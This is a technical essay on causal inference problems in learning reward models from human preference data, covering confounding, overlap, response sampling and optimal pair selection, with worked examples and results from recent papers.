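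Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse the problem like a drug trial, where the treatment is a prompt with two responses and the outcome is the annotator's preference. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, had already taken a similar approach to data in which people rate one text at a time.

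### Three conditions for learning from preferences

L(t) is the preference an annotator would express on seeing t, a prompt with two responses. Every annotator has an L(t) for every possible t, but the data include it only for the few that the annotator saw. A reward model has to predict the rest, which requires three conditions.

The first is consistency, which means the recorded preference is L(t) for the t the annotator saw. It fails if the answer also depends on something outside t, such as the annotator's mood. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people gave very different scores to identical exchanges, so we can't take consistency for granted.

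The second condition is unconfoundedness. Among annotators who are alike in everything we recorded, what they see must be unrelated to how they would judge it. A drug trial violates this condition if the sickest patients choose the new drug and nobody records how sick they were.

The third is overlap. Every kind of annotator must have some chance of seeing every t, or we will have to guess how some kinds would judge the values of t they never see.

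### When the judge is also the writer

Suppose half of an office's staff are cautious and pick the discreet reply 90% of the time, whatever the subject. The other half pick it 50% of the time. The cautious half write 80% of the prompts about contracts and 20% of the prompts about meetings. The table shows how often staff pick the discreet reply.

| Who judges each prompt | Contracts | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
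| The person who wrote it | 82% | 58% |
| A randomly chosen colleague | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, discretion seems to matter more for contracts, but the subject doesn't affect anyone's choices. Caution is a confounder because it influences both what people look at and how they judge it.

If the office records who made each judgement, it can compare each person's choices across the two subjects and find no difference. But if the cautious staff write all the contract prompts and nothing else, the design is nested and the figures become 90% and 50%. Recording the confounder still restores unconfoundedness, but the office can't make the comparison without overlap, which here means having the same staff work on both subjects.

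Real prompts depend on who writes them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people wrote prompts and rated the answers. The researchers tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted people's topics, and 11% of the associations were significant at a level that chance alone would reach 1% of the time. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example. But the link was loose, since in 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the writers were at least as mixed as random sampling would make them. Demographic traits may understate the confounding, because Raj found that they explained little of how people's ratings differ.

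Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of these people for *PRISM-X* (2026) to try models trained on the earlier ratings. A model that had learned a separate code for each user did only marginally better than one trained on everybody's pooled ratings. The researchers suggest that pooled training may achieve some personalisation, because what users ask partly indicates what they like. In the office, a model trained on pooled data could learn to be discreet about contracts because the people who usually ask about them are cautious. This would please them, but not a less cautious colleague who takes over the contracts. The small difference could also mean that people mostly like the same things. We could find out by asking people to judge answers to one another's prompts.

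Training can strengthen a confounded pattern. On the question site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions show the same pattern, so the cause is probably heavier traffic rather than better writing. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a language model to imitate the answers. The word "Happy" then appeared in 13.7% of the model's own answers, close to Monday's one-in-seven share of the week. After the model was trained with Direct Preference Optimization to prefer higher-scoring answers, the figure rose to 21.2%.

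### Overlap in words and in features

We can't expect overlap in the exact text. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked for repeated prompts in data from Arena, a site where visitors write prompts and vote on the answers of two models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, over 99.9% of the combinations of a prompt and a model pair had a single judgement, and only one combination had two.

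Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that people's preferences depend on the text only through a smaller number of underlying features, such as whether a reply is truthful or reveals a secret. Overlap is then needed only in the features. For example, two people who have never judged the same prompt may both have judged discreet and indiscreet replies about contracts. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, but if the features' effects are additive, we need to observe far fewer.

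PRISM shows that people with different beliefs can ask the same question even when nobody planned it. In one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, seven of the writers were religious and seven were not. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was effectively the same, so the choice of topic can't explain all of the differences.

This solution works only if the learner uses the right features. If it treats all questions about contracts as equivalent, but cautious people ask about unsigned contracts and others ask about published ones, the two groups' questions will seem to overlap when they don't.

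### Two qualities that usually go together

Overlap can be poor even when nobody chooses their own prompts. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on qualities including truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. These two scores have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made training sets with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and trained a reward model on each.

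On new data like the training set, the models' accuracy stayed near 68% at every correlation. On data that reversed the relationship, with a correlation of −0.8, the model trained with no correlation was 64.5% accurate and the one trained at 0.9 was 57.8% accurate, a loss of almost half the first model's advantage over guessing. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would not have noticed this difference. Even the model trained with no correlation did a few points worse on the reversed data, perhaps because answers are harder to compare when each is better in a different way.

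Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this is a shortage of rare cases, not a strict failure of identification. The next table shows the difference in a simple model. For the second column, we assume that each quality is equally likely to be present or absent. The third column shows how much data we would need to estimate the two effects as precisely as with no correlation, if preferences were a weighted sum of the two qualities.

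| Correlation | Cases with only one of the two qualities | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1× |
| 0.3 | 35% | 1.1× |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.6× |
| 0.63 (natural) | 18.5% | 1.7× |
| 0.9 | 5% | 5.3× |
| 1 | 0% | No amount is enough |

More data of the same kind would eventually solve the problem at a correlation of 0.9, but not at 1. Assigning the prompts to different people wouldn't help in either case, because the correlation is in the answers.

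### The empty cells

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, has a more serious gap. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the objective people were judging influenced the prompts they wrote as well as their judgements. People judging helpfulness asked for help with tasks such as creative writing, while people judging harmlessness tried to provoke unsafe answers.

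Suppose annotators choose between a full answer and a guarded one. The table shows how often they choose the full answer.

| Annotator's objective | Ordinary request | Risky request |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 88% | No data |
| Harmlessness | No data | 12% |

As with the replies that were both long and leaking, we can't tell whether the objective, the request, or both matter. Annotators judging helpfulness would choose the full answer to a risky request 88% of the time if only the objective matters, 12% if only the request does, and somewhere in between if both do.

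For an office assistant, the more dangerous empty cell is the one for risky requests judged for helpfulness. Staff mostly want help, and someone will eventually ask for something confidential. A model that has attributed all the caution to the objective will answer in full. Data in this cell would also help identify norms, because it would show whether people stay cautious without being told to. The other empty cell would show whether people focused on harmlessness refuse ordinary requests, which would be annoying but wouldn't leak anything.

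As with annotators and tasks, data from one of the two empty cells is enough if the effects of objective and request add up in log-odds. If they might interact, we need data from both.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem using Siththaranjan and colleagues' additional labels for HH-RLHF, which let them control how strongly the objective was tied to the type of prompt. They compared a basic reward model with a multihead model and an adversarial model. The multihead model extracts a shared set of features from the text and has a separate output, or "head", for each objective. The adversarial model adds a second network trained to predict the objective from the shared features, and training changes the features to make that prediction fail. This pushes the model towards features that work for both objectives and away from shortcuts based on the type of prompt.

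The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as risky prompts judged for helpfulness. A tie of 1 means each objective appeared with only one type of prompt.

| Strength of the tie | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With a perfect tie, all three models scored just under 55%, and the elaborate ones did no better than the basic one. With a few mismatched cases, the adversarial model gained 5.4 percentage points and the basic model only 1. So a better model can learn more from a few informative cases, but it still needs those cases to outperform the basic model.

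### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

Le and colleagues criticise Kobalczyk and van der Schaar for relying on changes to the data without offering a practical way to correct existing datasets. Their own method uses a standard formula from causal inference, which averages people's preferences over the confounder u:

P(y beats y′ if we assign them) = Σ P(y beats y′ | prompt, y, y′, u) P(u).

In HH-RLHF, u is the objective, so the formula requires the preference under each objective, including the ones in the empty cells. For a risky request in the table above, one term is 12% and the other could be anywhere from 12% to 88%, so the average could be from 12% to 50%.

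The published algorithm works around this problem by inserting each objective into the prompt in turn and training the model to prefer the same response every time. A choice made for harmlessness therefore also counts as a choice for helpfulness, which assumes an answer to the question we wanted to settle. On new examples from HH-RLHF, the method was 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points more accurate than ordinary Direct Preference Optimization for three small language models. Objectives and prompts are linked in these examples just as they are in the training data, so the test doesn't show whether the method works when they are mismatched. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may be incomplete if important confounders are missing from the data.

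Recording context is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows which combinations of annotator and context have no data. The data should include a code for each annotator, who wrote each prompt and what instructions people had. This is harder for public sites, where visitors bring real questions but rarely explain why they are asking. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a site run by the French government, notes that open-ended prompts make it difficult to separate the effect of an answer's style from a genuine preference. *MedArena* (2026) adjusts doctors' votes for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Neither kind of record would reveal whether the doctors who ask about rare diseases are also the ones who want long answers. To avoid the cost of labels, *ImplicitRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) learns from signals such as clicks and copied answers, but the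 people who produce these signals have also chosen their own prompts.

### Assigning prompts at random

Randomly assigning prompts to annotators breaks the link between them, including any link through confounders nobody thought of. It also creates overlap if the prompts are varied and each kind of annotator judges enough of them. In HH-RLHF, the objective was an instruction, so a developer could fill in the missing combinations of prompt and objective by giving the existing prompts to new annotators with the opposite instruction. An objective that people bring with them, such as a lawyer's habit of caution, is harder to reassign, but a developer can still give the lawyer prompts that other people wrote.

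*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) comes close to this design. It takes its prompts from collections of real conversations with chatbots and has at least three people judge each pair of responses independently. Annotators can't be assigned completely at random, because someone who doesn't program can't judge code. The overall score also averages only the three judgements that agree most. If four annotators gave scores of 2, 2, 1 and −3, the overall score would round to 2 and wouldn't reflect the −3.

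The main drawback of random assignment is that it makes the judgments less realistic. People who write their own prompts know what they need and can tell whether they got it. An employee judging a reply to a stranger's client may have to imagine what the client wanted, and may make up an opinion on the spot. Random assignment would then improve unconfoundedness but weaken consistency.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 people in five countries first judged responses to prompts written in advance, then wrote their own prompts and judged those responses. Researchers can therefore compare the same person's judgements on assigned and self-written prompts. But the assigned prompts always came first, so practice or fatigue could also explain any difference. Randomising the order would fix this at no extra cost.

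In PRISM-X, every participant wrote their own prompts in each of four domains, including controversial topics and emotional wellbeing, with the domains in random order. This guarantees overlap between people and domains, but not within a domain, since one person's controversial topic may be abortion and another's may be a football club.

An office that already has a large confounded dataset may need only a small random one. Lin and colleagues train a model g to predict ratings from all the available data, then use randomised data to correct its errors:

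estimate = average of g over texts the assistant would write + average of w × (actual rating − g) over randomised texts.

The weight w is how likely the assistant is to write a text, divided by how likely that text was to appear in the randomised data. Suppose all the weights are 1, and g comes from the staff's judgements of their own prompts and predicts that the discreet reply wins 82% of the time for contracts. If the discreet reply wins 70% of 200 randomly assigned judgements about contracts, the average error is −12 points and the corrected estimate is 70%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Lin and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is right on average even if g is badly wrong, as long as we know the probabilities used in the random assignment.

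The weights can make the estimate unstable. If the assistant would write a reply 50 times as often as it appears in the randomised data, a single person's rating of that reply counts 50 times. The randomised texts should therefore resemble what the assistant will write.

### Asking people for their reasons

When mismatched cases are hard to find, annotators could explain their choices. Someone who picks the guarded answer might write "this would reveal a client's data" or "I was told to choose the safest one". The first reason is about the request, and the second is about the objective. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines comparisons with such explanations to learn rewards for sequences of actions.

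Explaining a choice takes annotators longer than clicking on one, and their explanations may be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) draws on research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice when an experimenter swaps their choice for the option they rejected. In the paper's own experiments, annotators also failed to notice swapped preferences. Someone who can accept the opposite of their own choice may also explain a choice with a convincing reason that had nothing to do with why they made it. The paper recommends asking people to state their criteria before they choose, which at least prevents them from inventing criteria to fit the choice.

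Stated reasons are therefore more useful for deciding which cases to collect next than for replacing them. If several annotators say they chose a guarded answer because it protected a client, the office can give them a request where the client has already published the information and see whether they still choose a guarded answer.

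## Choosing the responses people compare

Annotators can choose only between the responses they see. Suppose an employee compares a short reply to a supplier with a longer one, and both keep a client's figures secret. Her choice may show that she likes short replies, but not whether she cares about discretion.

Suppose being discreet adds d to a reply's reward and being long adds l. The next table shows what the log-odds of her choices measure for four kinds of pair.

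| Pair | Log-odds of choosing the first reply |
|---|---|
| Discreet and long, or discreet and short | l |
| Discreet and long, or leaking and short | d + l |
| Discreet and short, or leaking and long | d − l |
| Discreet or leaking, at the same length | d |

Pairs of the second kind alone lack overlap, as in the earlier example, but the office can fix this by writing different replies.

### Why ordinary sampling gives similar answers

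Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling several answers independently from one or more language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, tested whether such answers differ in the ways people care about. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four short answers to each.

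Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each prompt, two answers leaned in opposite directions, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

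In every country, people's average choices varied widely around the balanced middle. The researchers then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the same range.

The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. When the researchers included those choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many people in each country still leaned towards survival values. The gap between people and models is therefore probably smaller than that figure suggests.

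On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained a traditional answer, and only 30% contained a survival answer. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help. If each answer had an independent 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would contain a traditional answer about 15% of the time, and we would need 23 answers to raise that to 60%.

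Negatively correlated sampling makes an answer less likely to enter the set if a similar one is already there. The researchers did this simply by asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The method reached 60% with four responses, and the share of sets with a survival answer also rose, to 53%.

They then tested whether the new candidates helped models learn. For prompts from PRISM, they prepared three sets of candidates: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. An automated judge picked whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition. They fine-tuned models on these choices and measured how often the judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models won about half the time when trained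 on either of the first two sets, and about 70–90% of the time when trained on the negatively correlated samples.

This experiment shows that the ordinary candidates varied too little to learn from, even when they came from 21 models. It doesn't show that the trained models would please traditional people, because the same judge supplied the training choices and scored the results.

### How much people agree

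The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three answers sampled this way and a default answer from Llama. The table compares the dataset with two others.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
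| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for studying agreement. Since every PRISM prompt has only one annotator, we can compare people only by assuming that different prompts test the same thing. PRISM also has little data on each person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in how people weighted features of the answers, but estimates of any one person's weights were hard to reproduce.

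In the YouGov survey, people differed a lot within each country, but the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel had found that the same dimensions separated countries on questions about religion, abortion and national pride. The researchers suggest that everyday requests are less political than those topics. If a company has offices in Italy and Brazil, then, nationality may not explain its staff's disagreements.

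Two countries can have similar preferences overall even when people within each disagree. If half the people in each country want a religious message of condolence and half want a secular one, the countries have the same split, but neither has a shared preference.

How much agreement we find also depends on which responses people compare. The survey's designers chose responses that were clearly different but equally plausible, which tends to bring out disagreement. If one response to each prompt had revealed a stranger's home address, most people would probably have rejected it, and we would have seen much more agreement. A dataset designed to reveal differences in values can therefore miss shared norms, because every response follows them. We can detect a norm only if some responses break it, and developers may have to write these on purpose because they train models not to produce them.

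*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) describes a way to check a dataset for this problem. A program looks for consistent differences between the paired responses, such as the use of emojis, which the paper calls the preferences that the dataset can measure. The program then estimates which differences the annotators favour. If an office ran this on its data and found no pairs that differed in discretion, it would know that more labels on those pairs couldn't reveal a norm of discretion.

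Using the program, Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. So even a preference that nearly everyone in one dataset shares may depend on where the researchers collected the data.

### Editing one quality at a time

Asking for "diverse values" produces answers that differ in many ways at once. For example, a traditional answer may also be longer or warmer than a secular one. To isolate the effect of discretion, we would need two answers that differ only in how discreet they are.

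Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to write such pairs. The model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model is trained to score the better version higher, without anyone having to list the irrelevant features. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with perfect edits and some simplifying assumptions, the number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features.

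A real edit can change more than the feature it targets. Removing a client's figures from a reply, for example, may also make it longer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer should help with that question, so a reward model that still scores the longer one higher must be relying on something irrelevant.

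Their reward model, built on a 9-billion-parameter language model, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test. Ordinary training gave 81.2%, and an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs gave 82.5%. The largest gain over that earlier method was on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. On difficult chat comparisons, however, the new method did worse than the earlier one in three of the six set-ups they tried.

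The unrelated questions could cause problems when the reward model is meant to learn norms. If somebody asks when the canteen opens and the reply reveals a client's figures, the reply is useless, but it is still a leak. Giving it the same score as a useless but discreet reply would train the reward model to ignore leaks when they are off topic. This method suits qualities that depend on the question, such as relevance, better than standards that apply to every task.

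Edits can also leave traces that reveal which response is meant to win. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied POVID, a dataset of questions about images in which each losing answer is a good answer with errors inserted. A reward model that never saw the images still picked the winning answer 99.5% of the time, because the inserted errors often came with irrelevant descriptions. A model trained with the images scored 100% on new POVID examples but as little as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on other datasets. An office could reduce this risk by having the same editor rewrite both replies but remove the leak from only one.

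A similar problem arises if the same two language models write every pair and one of them always writes the winner. Any habit of the winning model then looks like a reason for winning. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), models trained on such pairs got better at telling winners from losers, but their own performance did not improve as much. The gap was not as large when the pairs came from a larger pool of models and a judge picked the winners.

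### Pairs that should tie

We can also write pairs that differ only in something irrelevant and label them as ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this helps when a model's reward is a weighted sum of features. Training gives weight to an irrelevant feature if winners have more of it on average, or if it tends to occur alongside a relevant one. In a tie, the relevant features are equal and a coin flip decides the winner, so neither pattern appears among these pairs.

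Suppose the office's reward model gives a long discreet reply 2 points more than a short discreet one. It therefore predicts that the long reply will win 88% of the time. Coin flips make it win only 50% of the time, so training reduces the gap. If there were no gap, the tie would have no effect. Moya and colleagues show that the strength of the correction is proportional to

tanh(m/2) × (difference in the irrelevant features),

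where m is the gap in reward. The first factor is 0.76 for a gap of 2 and 0.10 for a gap of 0.2, so the first tie pushes nearly eight times as hard for the same difference in features.

Some ties increase reliance on irrelevant features. Predicting exactly which ties will do this takes a lot of computation. Moya and colleagues prove that a rule needing less computation, picking the ties with the largest gaps, is the best on average among rules that use only the gaps. They assume that the ties' feature differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution and that the ties' total weight in training is small.

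They tested the simple rule on a small language model with two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated positively with quality in training but negatively in the test. In the other, safe answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy on the test data after adding 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest gaps |
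|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 well-chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. But Moya and colleagues had planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew how to write correct ties. They acknowledge that they don't address how to construct reliable ties for natural data or how many to use.

Always naming the shorter reply as the winner would correct a bias towards length faster than picking the winner by coin flip. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which adds an opposite bias calibrated to cancel the original one. If the calibration is wrong, the method can introduce a new bias. Coin flips are safer, but they leave the original bias in the ordinary pairs.

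Either way, the developer has assumed that length doesn't matter. The office could test this assumption by having annotators judge the supposed ties. If they chose the long reply in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the result would be two standard errors from an even split. Annotators with opposite tastes could also produce an even split, so the office would need several judgements from each person.

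### Which pairs add the most information

Generating replies is usually cheaper than paying people to compare them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore suggests generating many candidates and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs. Choosing those pairs is a problem in optimal design, the branch of statistics that studies how to get the most information from a limited number of measurements.

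Let g be the list of differences between two replies, feature by feature, and let Σ be the average of g gᵀ over the chosen pairs. Han and colleagues prove that, after enough comparisons n, Direct Preference Optimization falls short of the best achievable model by at most

(C/n) × tr(I Σ⁺).

C is a constant, Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ in the directions where Σ has one, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I describes how much an error in each feature's weight would affect the final model. The paper also proves that, on average, no method can do better than a limit of the same form.

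To apply this to discretion and length, we write each difference as 1, −1 or 0 and measure the uncertainty about each weight by its diagonal entry in Σ⁻¹. This ignores that close choices give more information than one-sided ones.

| Pairs in the dataset | Uncertainty about discretion | Uncertainty about length |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| All discreet and long against leaking and short | Unlimited | Unlimited |
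| Half of those, half discreet and short against leaking and long | 1 | 1 |
| Half differing only in discretion, half only in length | 2 | 2 |

Pairs that differ in both qualities can be more efficient than pairs that differ in only one. Each comparison in the third row provides information about both weights, not just one as in the last row. But the third row relies on the two effects being additive. If they aren't, for example because people forgive a leak more easily in a short reply, the single-quality pairs will be easier to interpret.

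No choice of pairs can make up for candidate responses that are nearly identical. Han and colleagues have to assume that each prompt's candidates differ enough in every direction the learner needs to estimate. Negatively correlated sampling is meant to produce this kind of variation for values.

In simulations with 16 candidates for each of 200 prompts, their design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with one earlier method and 58–61% compared with another. Comparing the original model's most likely answers worked badly. From HH-RLHF, they chose 50% or 60% of the existing pairs and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred this model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

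This criterion may neglect rare violations. Suppose 1% of a model's replies contain leaks and, independently, half are long. With single-quality pairs, the best design by this criterion assigns about five labels to length for every one to leaks, because length varies far more across the model's replies. An office that cares more about leaks should reserve some comparisons for them.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method that collects a batch of possible comparisons and picks those that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses optimal design to learn one user's tastes, which helps in serving that person but can't show what the user shares with others.

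Another common method is to generate N answers and pair the best one with a rejected answer. Pukdee and Balcan (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N makes the chosen answer more clearly better than the rejected one but connects the answers less well through comparisons. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating answers is the bottleneck. They also suggest generating more answers that lie between the ones we most need to compare.

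### Repairing the model instead of the data

Li and colleagues argue that we can't remove every shortcut from a dataset because people don't notice them all. When they balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers in their test sets, reward models given only the text still did almost as well as before. So they left the data alone and trained a text-only model alongside the full one, giving extra weight to examples that the text-only model got wrong. This raised average accuracy on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. The method works because we know that a question about an image requires looking at the image, but we have no equally simple way to withhold discretion from a model while giving it everything else.

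Nobody has to specify the shortcut to use the factored reward model of Yang and colleagues, which predicts approval from only one part of its internal representation. Its average score barely changed with the length of mathematical solutions, whereas competing reward models scored shorter solutions higher. Language models trained with the factored model solved 89.6% of problems from unfamiliar datasets, compared with 83.1% for those trained with a standard reward model and 88.5% for those trained with the best competitor.

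*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the non-spurious factors behind people's ratings under either of two sets of assumptions. One set assumes that we know the spurious feature, such as length, and that it varies enough in the data. The method can then recover all the hidden factors that are independent of length. The guarantee doesn't cover discretion if discreet replies tend to be longer.

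In the other case, nobody knows what the spurious feature is, but we have ratings from several people. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and if people vary enough, we can identify the factors that everyone uses. If one employee judges replies by discretion, accuracy and length, and another by discretion, accuracy and emojis, the method would keep discretion and accuracy. These are the right factors if everyone uses all the good ones and no bad factor is common to all of them. Ng and colleagues point out that a spurious factor used by everyone would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one".

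Of these results, this one comes closest to identifying shared norms, but "shared" here means only that a factor affects everyone's ratings. If one employee likes long replies and another dislikes them, length still counts as shared because it affects both their ratings. Discretion doesn't count as shared if even one employee ignores it.

Their experiments tested only the version with a known spurious feature. When they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers, their method's worst accuracy across test conditions was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In product reviews with a planted link between topic and sentiment, the figures were 60% and 31%. Both datasets were artificial, and 63% is still not very good for a choice between two answers.

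Repairing the model is worthwhile when an office can't collect more data, but it can't supply judgements that people never made.

### Who decides which qualities count

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, a language model names the qualities that matter, edits the answers and supplies the labels. A fair objection is that the reward model therefore learns the language model's standards instead of people's. If the language model has no information about the office's rule on client figures, it may not list discretion, and the reward model would then not be sensitive to it.

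Srivastava and colleagues repeated their experiment with a weaker language model, Gemma 3, in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reward model still scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for the earlier method. This suggests that the method doesn't need an especially capable editor, but the objection still stands, because both editors come from Google and may well list the same qualities. Other companies' models might not help much either, since the 21 models in the Community Alignment study had such similar values. The RewardBench scores can't show whether the objection is right, because the benchmark contains no cases about this office's rules.

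The objection has less force if people choose the qualities and judge the pairs, and the language model only writes the pairs. An office could collect qualities from the reasons its staff give for their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that in PRISM, people's stated reasons matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but their general priorities hardly matched text measures designed to capture the same qualities. So when staff say they value "clarity", they may not mean the quality that the editor would change. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, warns that the way feedback is collected limits how informative it can be.

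The office should also include some edits that the language model classified as irrelevant, without telling the annotators which ones. If people consistently prefer one version, the model's list of relevant features was incomplete. For example, the model might classify including a client's name as a matter of style, while the staff reject every reply that mentions it. The office could then ask the staff whether they would object if a colleague sent such a reply.
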